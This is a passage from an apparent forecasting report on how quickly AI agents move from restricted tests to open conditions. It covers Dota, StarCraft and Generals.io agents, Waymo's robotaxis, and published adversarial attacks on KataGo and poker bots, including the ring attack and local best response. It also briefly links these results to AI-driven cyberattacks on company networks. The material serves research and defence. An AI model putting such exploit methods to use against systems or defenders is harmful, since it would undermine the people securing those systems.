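C(17, 5) × C(12, 5) = 6,188 × 792 ≈ 4.9 million.

The same calculation for 117 heroes gives about 22 quadrillion possible pairings. OpenAI Five used 15% of the heroes, so it met only about one in 4.6 billion of these pairings.

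The choice of heroes can decide a game before it starts. On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five picked its own heroes for the first two games and estimated its chances of winning at 95% and 76%. For the third, the audience deliberately picked a bad combination for the program, which estimated its chances at 2.9% and lost (OpenAI, 2018).

OpenAI expected more heroes to be easy to add, because going from 5 to 18 had hardly slowed training. When OpenAI tried a pool of 25, OpenAI Five played the new heroes at about the level of the top 5% of players, but was not improving fast enough to reach professional level before the match with OG. OpenAI then retired the program, which made no further attempts, so the lag to a victory with all the heroes is right-censored at ten months.

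### Four days against the public

From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five online, to find out whether people could exploit it consistently. The program won 7,215 of 7,257 games, or 99.4%. The total includes 3,140 games that the human players abandoned, possibly mostly when they were losing. Without those games, the rate is 99.0%.

Of the 3,193 teams, 29 beat the program a total of 42 times, so 13 of those wins came from teams that had already beaten it. Some teams may have found a strategy that worked more than once, or they may have been better or played more games. Berner and colleagues' totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, but each team's results in order could be.

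The 99.4% figure is the right one for forecasting a random public game. It is much weaker evidence about games against a professional team with a month to prepare, and OG played only two games. Volunteers playing for four days also search for weaknesses less thoroughly than a program trained to beat one particular agent.

### AlphaStar

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies on a map too large to fit on one screen. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, each by 5–0 in private matches. The matches used one map and one of the game's three races (sets of units with different abilities). AlphaStar could also view everything visible on the map at once, while a person has to move a camera.

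In January 2019, a version of DeepMind's AlphaStar that had to move a camera lost a live game to MaNa. The loss doesn't show how much the camera mattered, because it was a single game with a newly trained version, and MaNa had had a month to think about his five earlier games against AlphaStar. OpenAI Five had also beaten good professionals in private before losing in public.

Later that year, AlphaStar played on the public European ladder, which matches players of similar strength and ranks them by results. It used a camera view, had limits on how fast it could act, and played all three races. In October 2019, DeepMind reported in Nature that AlphaStar had reached Grandmaster, the top league, and ranked above 99.8% of players.

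About ten months passed between AlphaStar's private wins and this publication, and by then it was no longer limited to one map and one race and no longer had a view of the whole map. Reaching Grandmaster is not the same as beating the best players in the world, so the lag to beating them is longer or still open. AlphaStar also played anonymously, which kept opponents from treating it differently from a person but made it hard for them to study it and prepare, so open play doesn't necessarily involve adaptive opponents.

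### The Generals.io agent

A case from the online strategy game Generals.io comes closer to testing adaptation. Players spread across a grid, build armies and try to capture the opponent's general, whose position is hidden at first. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) describes an agent that had reached the top 0.003% of the one-on-one leaderboard by July 2025.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) present the agent's successor in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* and say the earlier agent placed in the top 25. If this is the same result as the percentile given earlier, the leaderboard must list more than 800,000 accounts. Only 14,616 players took part in ranked games during the two months of the new test. Placing 25th among them would be the top 0.17%, so a percentile is hard to interpret without knowing who is in the ranking.

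The new agent played 1,147 rated games on the public ladder between 8 April and 8 June 2026 and won 82.5% of them. It came first in all ten weekly standings. The table groups its games against people by the opponent's rating at the time.

| Opponent's rating | Games | Agent's wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 80 | 346 | 306 | 88.4% |
| 80–89 | 235 | 198 | 84.3% |
| 90–99 | 330 | 263 | 79.7% |
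| 100 or above | 158 | 110 | 69.6% |
| All | 1,069 | 877 | 82.0% |

Using the overall 82% to forecast a game against one of the strongest players would overestimate the agent's chances by about 12 percentage points. The average also depends heavily on who happened to play. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player of all time, played 249 of the 1,069 games.

Straka and colleagues kept recording games against the two highest-rated humans until 20 September. The agent beat Mithraaaa 189–67, which leaves no real doubt that it was stronger. Its 32–18 record against shimatetsu is less conclusive. The score within the planned two months was 25–17, and an agent only as strong as shimatetsu would do at least that well about 14% of the time. The result becomes statistically significant only when the eight later games are included, of which the agent won seven.

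Unlike OpenAI's 2017 bot, the agent did not change during the test, and the site publishes recordings of every game, so opponents had two months to study how it played. There is no clear sign that they caught up. The agent's lead over the next player was 2.7 rating points in the first weekly table and 16.8 in the last, though the comparison is imperfect because the site's rating also rises as a player completes more games. Even Mithraaaa, who won about a quarter of the games, was playing to win on a ladder, not searching full-time for a flaw.

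The new test began nine months after the 2025 paper. Both agents played one-on-one on the public ladder, so the new test removed none of the earlier rules. The new agent used about 19 times as many processor hours as the earlier one (672 instead of 36, on a newer chip) and no longer relied on human games. The game's team and free-for-all versions remain untested.

### The lags side by side

| Agent | From | To | Lag | What the interval removed | What remained |
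|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Fan Hui, October 2015 | Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 5 months | Weaker opponent | Top-ranked player, beaten after 19 months |
| Dota 2 bot, one against one | Semi-professional, July 2017 | Sumail, August 2017 | 1 month | Weaker opponent | Unusual strategies |
| OpenAI Five | Amateurs, June 2018 | OG, April 2019 | 10 months | Fixed heroes, missing features, extra couriers, weaker opponents | 100 of the 117 heroes |
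| AlphaStar | Two professionals, December 2018 | Grandmaster, October 2019 | 10 months | Single map and race, view of the whole map | The world's best players |
| Generals.io agent | Top 25, July 2025 | First place, April 2026 | 9 months | Stronger players above it | Team and free-for-all games |

These lags range from one to ten months, but other reasonable choices of start and end would change them. If the Dota 2 lag started at the victory over Dendi, it would be 20 months to the victory over OG, and the main restriction removed would be the one-against-one format. Three of the five rows also stop short of full rules or the best humans, so treating them as completed would make progress look faster than it was.

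### Why other fields may take longer

The developers of these agents could practise on an almost perfect copy of the target. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 ranked games in their simulator, and its board matched the real game's after every turn. Nobody has such an exact copy of a company's network, staff and security team. Even Zero Energy left out real users and cloud services.

An exact copy also lets an agent practice much faster than real time. The Generals.io agent trained on about 40 billion turns in a week, which would take about 630 years at the game's normal speed. OpenAI Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years in ten months, and OpenAI acknowledged that collecting so much experience can be impractical outside a simulation. By comparison, one copy of Zero Energy could host only about 570 runs a year at GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed. Language models may need far less practice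 because they start with broad knowledge, but nobody can speed up a human security team to give them more practice.

Developers also know exactly what to improve in games, because each one ends in a win, a loss or a draw. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026) value games as tests of language models for this reason in *Game Arena*, but they still had to specify the goal in poker. Without an instruction to maximise expected winnings, a model might reasonably have played cautiously to protect its money. The goal is harder to define on a defended network, where testers might measure success by captured machines, time or the final outcome.

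The last problem is that successful projects are much more likely to become famous. Suppose ten teams each try to beat the best humans at a different game. Five succeed, after 5, 8, 10, 12 and 20 months, and the other five give up after two years. Someone who hears only about the successes would calculate a median lag of 10 months, but the median for all ten is more than 20. Berner and colleagues' list is useful partly because it includes OpenAI Five's private defeat by Team Secret.

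Some features of the record make the lags too long instead. The International takes place once a year, and public matches need willing opponents, so a program may be ready months before it can win in public. The first teams also spend time on problems that later teams can skip. After the victory over OG, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch with the finished design. After two months of training, with about a fifth of the compute, the new agent was winning more than 98% of its games against the original.

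Lack of interest can also lengthen a lag. Straka and colleagues mention a 2018 Generals.io agent that reportedly won 77% of its games against a simple rule-based program. The lag from that agent to first place on the ladder was more than seven years, and few researchers worked on the game during that time. A company's network or a bank attracts far more effort, so a forecaster should record how many teams were trying, and how hard, next to each lag.

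## Game agents against opponents trained to beat them

Several of the agents above beat the best human players, who were trying to win in the ordinary way. An adaptive opponent can instead look for positions that an agent misplays, however rare they are in normal games. Researchers have built programs to do this since at least 2016, and most of the agents they attacked were easy to beat, including a Go program far stronger than any human.

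### Exploitability and how to estimate it

Exploitability, the worst-case measure from the earlier rock-paper-scissors example, has an exact formula. Let *u*(*σ*, *τ*) be the average score of strategy *σ* against an opponent's strategy *τ*, and let *v* be the average score that perfect play guarantees. For games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a definition equivalent to

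exploitability(*σ*) = *v* − min over *τ* of *u*(*σ*, *τ*).

Take a rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%. Perfect play guarantees an average of 0, so *v* = 0. The player's average score depends on the opponent's move:

- against rock: 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1
- against paper: 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3
- against scissors: 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2

An opponent who mixes moves gets a weighted average of these results, so no mix does better than always playing paper. The player's exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3 points per round.

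Nobody can calculate the minimum exactly for a game as large as Go, so researchers freeze the agent and train an attacker against it. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that fixing the opponent turns the game into a single-player problem, which ordinary learning methods can tackle. But training may stop short of the best response. If an attacker learns to play paper 70% of the time and rock 30%, it wins 0.18 points per round from the biased player (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.1). This proves that the exploitability is at least 0.18, although the true value is 0.3. An attacker that tried only rock and scissors would lose and prove nothing. A trained attacker's winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, and a failed attack is only weak evidence that an agent is safe.

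### The first attack on KataGo

KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. It learned by playing against itself, using more than 15,000 GPU days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained attackers against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attackers could enter any position into KataGo's neural network and see its output, but could not read its weights.

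An attacker that starts with random moves loses every game against a strong opponent, so it has little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the attacker against an early version of KataGo and switched to later versions as its win rate rose. They then gave KataGo more visits, the unit of search, so that it examined more continuations before each move.

Their first attacker was trained in 20 GPU days, 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only against KataGo without search. The researchers then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the repaired version.

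They trained a second attacker against this repaired version, using just under 14% of KataGo's training compute. This attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. The table shows the attacker's results against KataGo without the rule on passing.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
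| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, and each side plays black equally often, two perfect players would average 0. An opponent that beats KataGo in 97.3% of games averages 0.946 (2 × 0.973 − 1), so KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.946 out of a maximum of 1. More search helped KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move even on a fast home computer.

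The attacker plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. Top professionals beat amateurs and KataGo beats top professionals, yet this attacker beats KataGo. A single rating for each player can't represent this cycle, so a forecaster can't predict how an agent will do against a trained attacker from either side's results against people. KataGo's own estimates wouldn't help either, because for most of a typical lost game it put its chance of winning above 99%, often until one move before it lost the ring.

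Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody before them who had exploited these weaknesses, even though an attacker could do so in almost every game. The Generals.io agent's two months on a public ladder are therefore weak evidence that it has no similar flaw.

### Retraining against the known attack

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began running 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits per move. The 95% interval for its win rate is 0% to 7%.

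Wang and colleagues trained the old attacker for another 1,155 GPU days, about half as much as before. It won 47% of 400 games against the new version of KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 17.5% of 40 games at 100,000. The interval of 0% to 7% was correct for further games against the old attacker, but a forecaster who applied it to the retrained one would have been badly wrong, even though KataGo had the advantage of more search in the later games.

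Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, which had received more than twice as much of the special training. The defended program never lost to the original attacker, but a refined attacker, trained with 8% of the compute used for the defence, won 92% of games. The paper's introduction doesn't include the amount of search KataGo used in those games. At stated search levels, refined ring attackers won 65% of games against the December 2023 network and 56% against the May 2024 network (see the table below).

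The developers had added positions from two new attacks to the training data in February 2024, so the May network had also trained on them. One of these attacks used an entirely different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't legally recapture. This attacker beat the December network in 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% as much compute as the network. It won less often when KataGo searched more.

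### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A developer could also look for new attacks before anyone else does. For nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself.

Each new version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the attacker it was training against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The new versions also beat the attackers from earlier rounds. Someone who tested only against known attackers would have concluded that the method worked.

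New attackers still succeeded. One from outside the nine rounds used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute and won 81% of games at 512 visits. The attacker from the final round used 26% of that compute and won 90%, though it won less often when KataGo searched more. Both used further variants of the ring attack that a person would defend against about as easily as the original, but learning to counter one variant did not reliably help KataGo against the next.

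A third possible defence was a different kind of neural network. KataGo used a convolutional network, which mostly processes small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might have had trouble recognising a large ring. The researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that with 32,768 visits it plays as well as the best humans. With twice as many visits, it lost 78% of games to a refined ring attacker. With 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original attacker, which had never trained against it. The convolutional architecture alone therefore doesn't explain the weakness, and the researchers suspect that self-play training is the cause.

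| Defence | Attacker | Defended program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, December 2023 | Two-stone trick | 512 | 91% |
| Retraining, December 2023 | Refined ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Retraining, May 2024 | Refined ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | New attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds | Final-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
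| Vision transformer | Refined ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences had some value. At 4,096 visits, the original attacker beat the undefended KataGo in 97% of games, while the new attacker beat the nine-round version in only 4%. Winning at high search levels also took more compute than before. A forecast about such an attack should state how much compute the attacker may use and how much the defended program may search. Without both limits, the question "Can anyone reliably beat the nine-round version?" could resolve either way.

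In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Since training against a known attack takes comparatively little compute, a developer's main difficulty is finding unknown attacks before attackers do.

### KataGo in 2026

In a March 2026 Go Magic interview, KataGo's creator, David Wu, said that the program now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. He credited positions that people had added to the training data by hand. But he called the underlying problem "still unsolved", because the ring can combine with other features of the board in too many ways for examples to cover. He expects the network to keep misevaluating some configurations.

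*ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers cut the existing ring attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. KataGo's developers have also released transformer networks, and AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* says they make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Neither finding shows how the networks would do against an attacker trained to beat them. There seems to be no published attack of that kind on KataGo's transformer networks, so we don't know how exploitable they are. Given what happened to the earlier vision transformer, it would be unwise to assume that the new design has removed the weakness.

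### Poker programs and a simple attacker

Go programs are not unusual in this respect. In poker, a tournament can make programs look almost equally good when all of them are easy to exploit. The Annual Computer Poker Competition ranked programs by having them play each other at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In 2016, less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand decided each match among the top three. (The big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets that start a hand.)

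Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested four of the competition's programs with a method called local best response. It works in three steps:

1. It starts by treating all private hands the opponent could hold as equally likely. After each of the opponent's actions, it multiplies the probability of each hand by the probability that the program would take that action with it, and rescales the results to sum to one.
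2. For each bet it could make, it calculates the average profit, counting both the chance that the opponent folds and the chance of winning if the opponent stays in. It assumes that nobody will bet again.
3. It picks the most profitable action, or folds if none is profitable.

This attacker looks only one action ahead and needs no training. However, it requires knowing how the program would act with every possible hand, which a human opponent never learns. The table shows its winnings, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, when it could choose from 56 actions. One version used the method throughout, and the other only checked or called in the first two of the four betting rounds.

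| Program | Method used in all rounds | Method used in last two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 763 | 3,763 |
| Act1 2016 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

A player who folds every hand loses 750, so all four programs were at least four times as exploitable as that player. Slumbot lost 12 to the winner of the 2016 competition, less than a three-hundredth of what it lost to the patient version of this attacker. The tournament order also did not predict exploitability, since Slumbot had beaten Act1 but lost more to the attacker.

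The difference between the columns shows how much a lower bound depends on the attacker. The impatient version bet too early, before it had learned much about the opponent's cards. Anyone who had run only that version would have put Hyperborean 2013's exploitability at 619 or more, and might have thought the program less exploitable than a player who folds every hand.

In another test, the attacker lost to an exploitable program that distinguished between all possible hands but considered only a few bet sizes. When the attacker used only those sizes, it lost 536 per hand, although a perfect response using them would have won 90. When it could choose from all 56 actions, it won 2,403 per hand.

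Later programs did better. *DeepStack* (2017) presents a poker program designed to approximate unexploitable play, and local best response lost more than 350 per hand against it. The developers concluded that the program either was much less exploitable or had weaknesses that only an attacker looking further ahead could find. Even with that uncertainty, it is the best evidence in this record that developers can make a program less exploitable by aiming for that directly instead of aiming to win tournaments.

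Local best response relies on knowledge of poker, so researchers have also developed attackers that learn for themselves. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) describes one that learns while searching ahead. Wang and colleagues report that this attacker won 90% of Go games against a copy of DeepMind's AlphaZero that did not search, and 65% when the copy used 800 search visits per move.

### Fighting games and image classifiers

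Ding reports a similar test with the video game Street Fighter II. The researchers took the best agent from each of six training methods, froze it, and trained a new agent to beat it. The new agents' average win rates ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the frozen agent's training method and side of the screen.

One of the six was league training, the method behind AlphaStar, in which some agents train specifically to exploit others. Wang and colleagues had suggested that it might produce more robust agents than self-play. On the left side of the screen, it produced an agent rated 600 points above the best agent from the simplest two-player method, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 97% against that agent. But the stronger agent was barely more robust. Trained attackers beat it 94% of the time and beat the weaker agent 96% of the time.

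These agents were far from superhuman, and the game's built-in computer opponents beat most of them. People also beat them fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as defending and kicking low at the right moment. The figures are therefore weaker evidence about very strong agents than the KataGo studies, but they show that the weakness isn't unique to Go.

Image classifiers have a longer history of the same problem. An attacker can change a picture slightly so that a program mislabels it. *Position* (2025) describes a cycle in which each defence stops a specific attack and then fails against another. Training on altered pictures stopped attacks that computed the change in a single step, so researchers developed attacks that used several steps. Defensive distillation stopped those, until somebody broke it too. A proper test of a defence, called adaptive evaluation, therefore gives attackers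 time to study it and design a new attack.

### What a forecaster can take from this

If an opponent can practise against a copy of an agent, the forecast should give very little weight to the agent's win rate against ordinary opponents. The same goes for a defence's success against attacks its developers already knew. A forecaster should look for results from new attackers that trained against the current version, and treat even their success rate as a lower bound.

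When a game agent has not been tested against opponents trained to beat it, published attacks on the Go program KataGo support a high probability that a well-resourced attacker would succeed. Researchers attacked six versions or relatives of KataGo with newly trained or refined attackers. Each program lost at least 42% of its games against one of these attackers while using 4,096 or more search visits per move. The six results are not independent, because the programs trained in similar ways and the attackers used much the same method. Researchers are also more likely to publish successful attacks than failed ones, so the true success rate is probably lower than the published one.

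The attackers also had advantages that many real opponents lack. They could query a frozen copy of the target as often as they liked, and they lost only computing time when they failed, even over thousands of games. On a company network with active defenders, the first few failures might get an intruder locked out. The target might also change during the attack. KataGo's retraining in December 2022 made the existing attacker nearly useless until the researchers put another 1,155 GPU days into it. A developer who updates a system faster than attackers can adapt may stay ahead of them without fixing the underlying weakness.

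The attacker trained to beat KataGo did much worse against two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against, winning only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. At these rates, an attacker would usually need many attempts to win once.

But close monitoring doesn't rule out a successful first attempt. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. He then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server that the team did not control. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would normally be almost certain to win. Other people have since used the method against several other Go programs. An attacker who can practise on a public system may therefore need very few attempts against a similar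 private one.

In a cyberattack by an AI system, the defender would be the adaptive opponent. A security team that can run the same model against a copy of its network could look for habits that reveal the model's presence or waste its time, as the researchers did with KataGo. This is easiest with open-weight models, which the team can run as often as it likes, and hardest with a model that only the attacker has, which the team might first encounter during the attack.

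## Autonomous driving from closed courses to public streets

Driverless cars took far longer than game agents to get from a restricted test to open conditions. Almost 13 years passed between the first successful race through mock city streets and the first driverless rides for the public. Real streets, unlike closed courses, contain people who get in a car's way, sometimes on purpose. But such opposition seems to have caused very little of the delay, so the 13 years are probably a poor estimate of how long it takes to cope with opposition.

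### DARPA's three races

Between 2004 and 2007, DARPA held three races for vehicles with nobody on board and nobody steering by remote control.

| Date | Course | Conditions | Finishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 March 2004 | 150 miles of the Mojave Desert | No other traffic | None |
| 8 October 2005 | 132 miles of desert, with three tunnels and over 100 sharp turns | No other traffic, ten-hour limit | 5 of 23, one of them over the limit |
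| 3 November 2007 | 60 miles of streets on a former air base | Traffic rules, other vehicles, six-hour limit | 6 of 11 |

The best vehicle in 2004 covered 7.32 miles, about 5% of the route. Nineteen months later, 22 of the 23 finalists went farther, and Stanford University's car won, averaging 19 miles per hour. Anyone extrapolating from that improvement could easily have expected driverless taxis by 2010.

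The 2007 race was a better test of city driving. The vehicles had to obey traffic law, merge, and deal with each other and with cars driven by people. But the course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and a team could win by completing 60 miles once.

### From one city to fourteen

Google started a self-driving car project in 2009 that later became Waymo, a company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In October 2020, Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix, Arizona. This was 15 years after the 2005 desert race and 12 years and 11 months after the 2007 race, which is the fairer starting point because it involved streets and traffic.

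The end date is generous, since the service covered only part of one metropolitan area. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that the service expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. Denver, San Diego and Tampa followed in September 2026, bringing the total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026).

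| Milestone | Date | Years since the 2007 race |
|---|---|---|
| Public rides without a driver in Phoenix | October 2020 | 12.9 |
| First million driverless miles announced | February 2023 | 15.3 |
| 220 million driverless miles | March 2026 | 18.4 |
| 271.3 million driverless miles | June 2026 | 18.7 |
| Public service in 14 cities | September 2026 | 18.8 |

Waymo (2023) announced its first million miles more than two years after the launch. Its cars now drive 4 million miles a week, according to Stumpf in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*, so they cover a million miles in less than two days. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that they completed 1,528,823 rides in California alone in September 2026.

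Waymo compares its crashes up to June 2026 with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault. The table gives crashes per million miles.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

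The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, independently checked Waymo's record. It reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and kept only crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. It counted 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than for human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact, chance variation in the crash count gives a 95% interval of roughly 59% to 75% for that reduction. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

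Both comparisons cover limited conditions. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, and Waymo says that the five areas in its comparison get no appreciable snow. The human averages also include drunk and drowsy drivers, so a car can beat the average without being safer than a careful driver.

### Forecasts and what happened

Developers were usually too optimistic, especially about scale. In September 2012, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years, but it took eight years for the public to get rides without a driver. In April 2019, Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla had no robotaxi service until 2025.

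Waymo and Jaguar announced in March 2018 that they would build up to 20,000 cars for Waymo's service in the first two years of production, which was to start by 2020. That number was a ceiling, not a forecast, but the fleet had only about 4,000 cars in October 2026. According to Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, the company reportedly now wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. A recall in June had already covered nearly 4,000 Waymo cars, so the fleet seems to have grown little between June and October. It would have to grow much faster to double in the last ten weeks of the year.

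The best-known sceptical forecast came from RAND, where Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to safety* how far autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They concluded that existing fleets would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years, so developers could not prove safety on the road before selling rides to the public. The engineering news site GlobalSpec quotes Paddock as saying that no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles at the time.

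Ten years later, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. The estimate in years was a poor guide because it was based on fleets staying small. But Kalra and Paddock were right about the order of events, since Waymo drove nearly all of those miles after opening the service and so could not have used them as evidence for opening it.

### The miles needed to prove a low death rate

In the United States, about 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven when Kalra and Paddock made their calculation. Suppose a driverless fleet had exactly this death rate, *F* per mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the fleet is no worse than human drivers, we need so many death-free miles that this chance falls to 5%:

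*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 275 million miles.

*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about 12.5 years.

A safe fleet could also easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate would have a 74% chance. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, even if the car was not at fault.

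Showing that a fleet is clearly better than human drivers takes much longer. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites a RAND estimate of 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, and estimates from Volvo and Mobileye of 5 billion miles for a 50% improvement and 30 billion for 99.9%. The paper criticises all three for using a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate when there are few crashes, and proposes a method designed for zero to ten fatal crashes.

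RAND's most quoted figure is 8.8 billion miles, the distance needed to estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. A hundred cars would need about 400 years to drive that far. In the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, one participant asked why anyone would assume only a hundred cars. With 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day on 250 days a year, it would take 14 years. At Waymo's present 4 million miles a week, it would take 42 years, or about eight and a half with five times as many cars.

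Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the 275 million needed for the proof, and we can't treat them as death-free. Waymo's most severe crash category combines deaths with serious injuries, and the published reduction implies about three such crashes. The 1.09 figure also covers all American roads, including motorways and country roads, while Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

The calculation also assumes that neither the system nor its use changes while the miles are being driven, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). Waymo has changed its software, vehicles and cities many times. If each change made the cars safer, the old miles understate their current safety. After a bad update, the old miles could overstate it, and several months might pass before the totals revealed the problem.

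### Why it took so long

The need for greater reliability alone could account for most of the 13 years. In the 2007 race, 5 of 11 vehicles failed to finish 60 miles, a failure rate of 45%. A human driver on city streets has a crash with a serious injury or death about 0.21 times per million miles, or a 0.0013% chance over 60 miles. Matching that rate would mean cutting failures by a factor of about 36,000, or halving them 15 times. Doing so in the 155 months to October 2020 would require one halving every ten months.

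The comparison is loose because a car that stalls on a racecourse hurts nobody. If the standard were any crash that causes an injury, 11 halvings would be enough, or one every 14 months. By either standard, the developers could have improved quickly and steadily throughout and still needed the whole period.

Rare situations make those last halvings slow. The 11 finalists of 2007 could cover at most 660 miles together, so they would have had less than a 0.1% chance of meeting a situation that comes up once in a million miles. Waymo's fleet would now meet it about four times a week. If there are a thousand such situations, a car meets one of them every thousand miles on average, and a car that can handle 99% of them still gets into trouble about every 100,000 miles.

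Cars that have driven hundreds of millions of miles still run into new problems. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Two weeks later, its cars added to San Francisco's Fourth of July traffic jams, and the mayor raised the matter with the state (Barmann, 2026, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*). Nobody was trying to defeat the cars in either case. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) lists the need for several kinds of sensor first, because cameras alone were not enough.

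The law affected where companies could operate more than when the technology was ready. Arizona put few legal obstacles in Waymo's way, but the public service there still took until 2020. San Francisco's came two years later, and stricter regulators and harder streets probably both contributed to the delay. Regulators can also end a service. General Motors' robotaxi company, Cruise, lost its California permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. Measuring the lag from Waymo alone leaves out this well-funded competitor that gave up.

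Cost explains more of the slow growth since 2020 than of the years before. Waymo has to buy more cars, equip them with sensors, find somewhere to keep them and pay staff to help them remotely, whereas a program that beats a Go champion can run on a second computer the next day. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars now carry no passenger for nearly half the miles they drive in California.

### People who attack robotaxis

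Hostility towards Waymo's vehicles began before its public service. By the end of 2018, people in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, had attacked the company's test vans at least 21 times in two years, throwing stones and slashing tyres. Waymo still launched the service in the Phoenix area. If hostility had been an important cause of delay, the company would probably have started somewhere friendlier.

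The attacks continued as the service spread. Activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis with traffic cones in July 2023, and a crowd there burned a Waymo in February 2024. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025. In July 2026, Los Angeles police arrested a man on suspicion of attacking a Waymo in East Hollywood, according to *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026). The same month, Barmann described an attack in San Francisco that left a passenger helpless inside the car. Stopping for vandals risks only delay and damage when the car is empty, but it can endanger a passenger.

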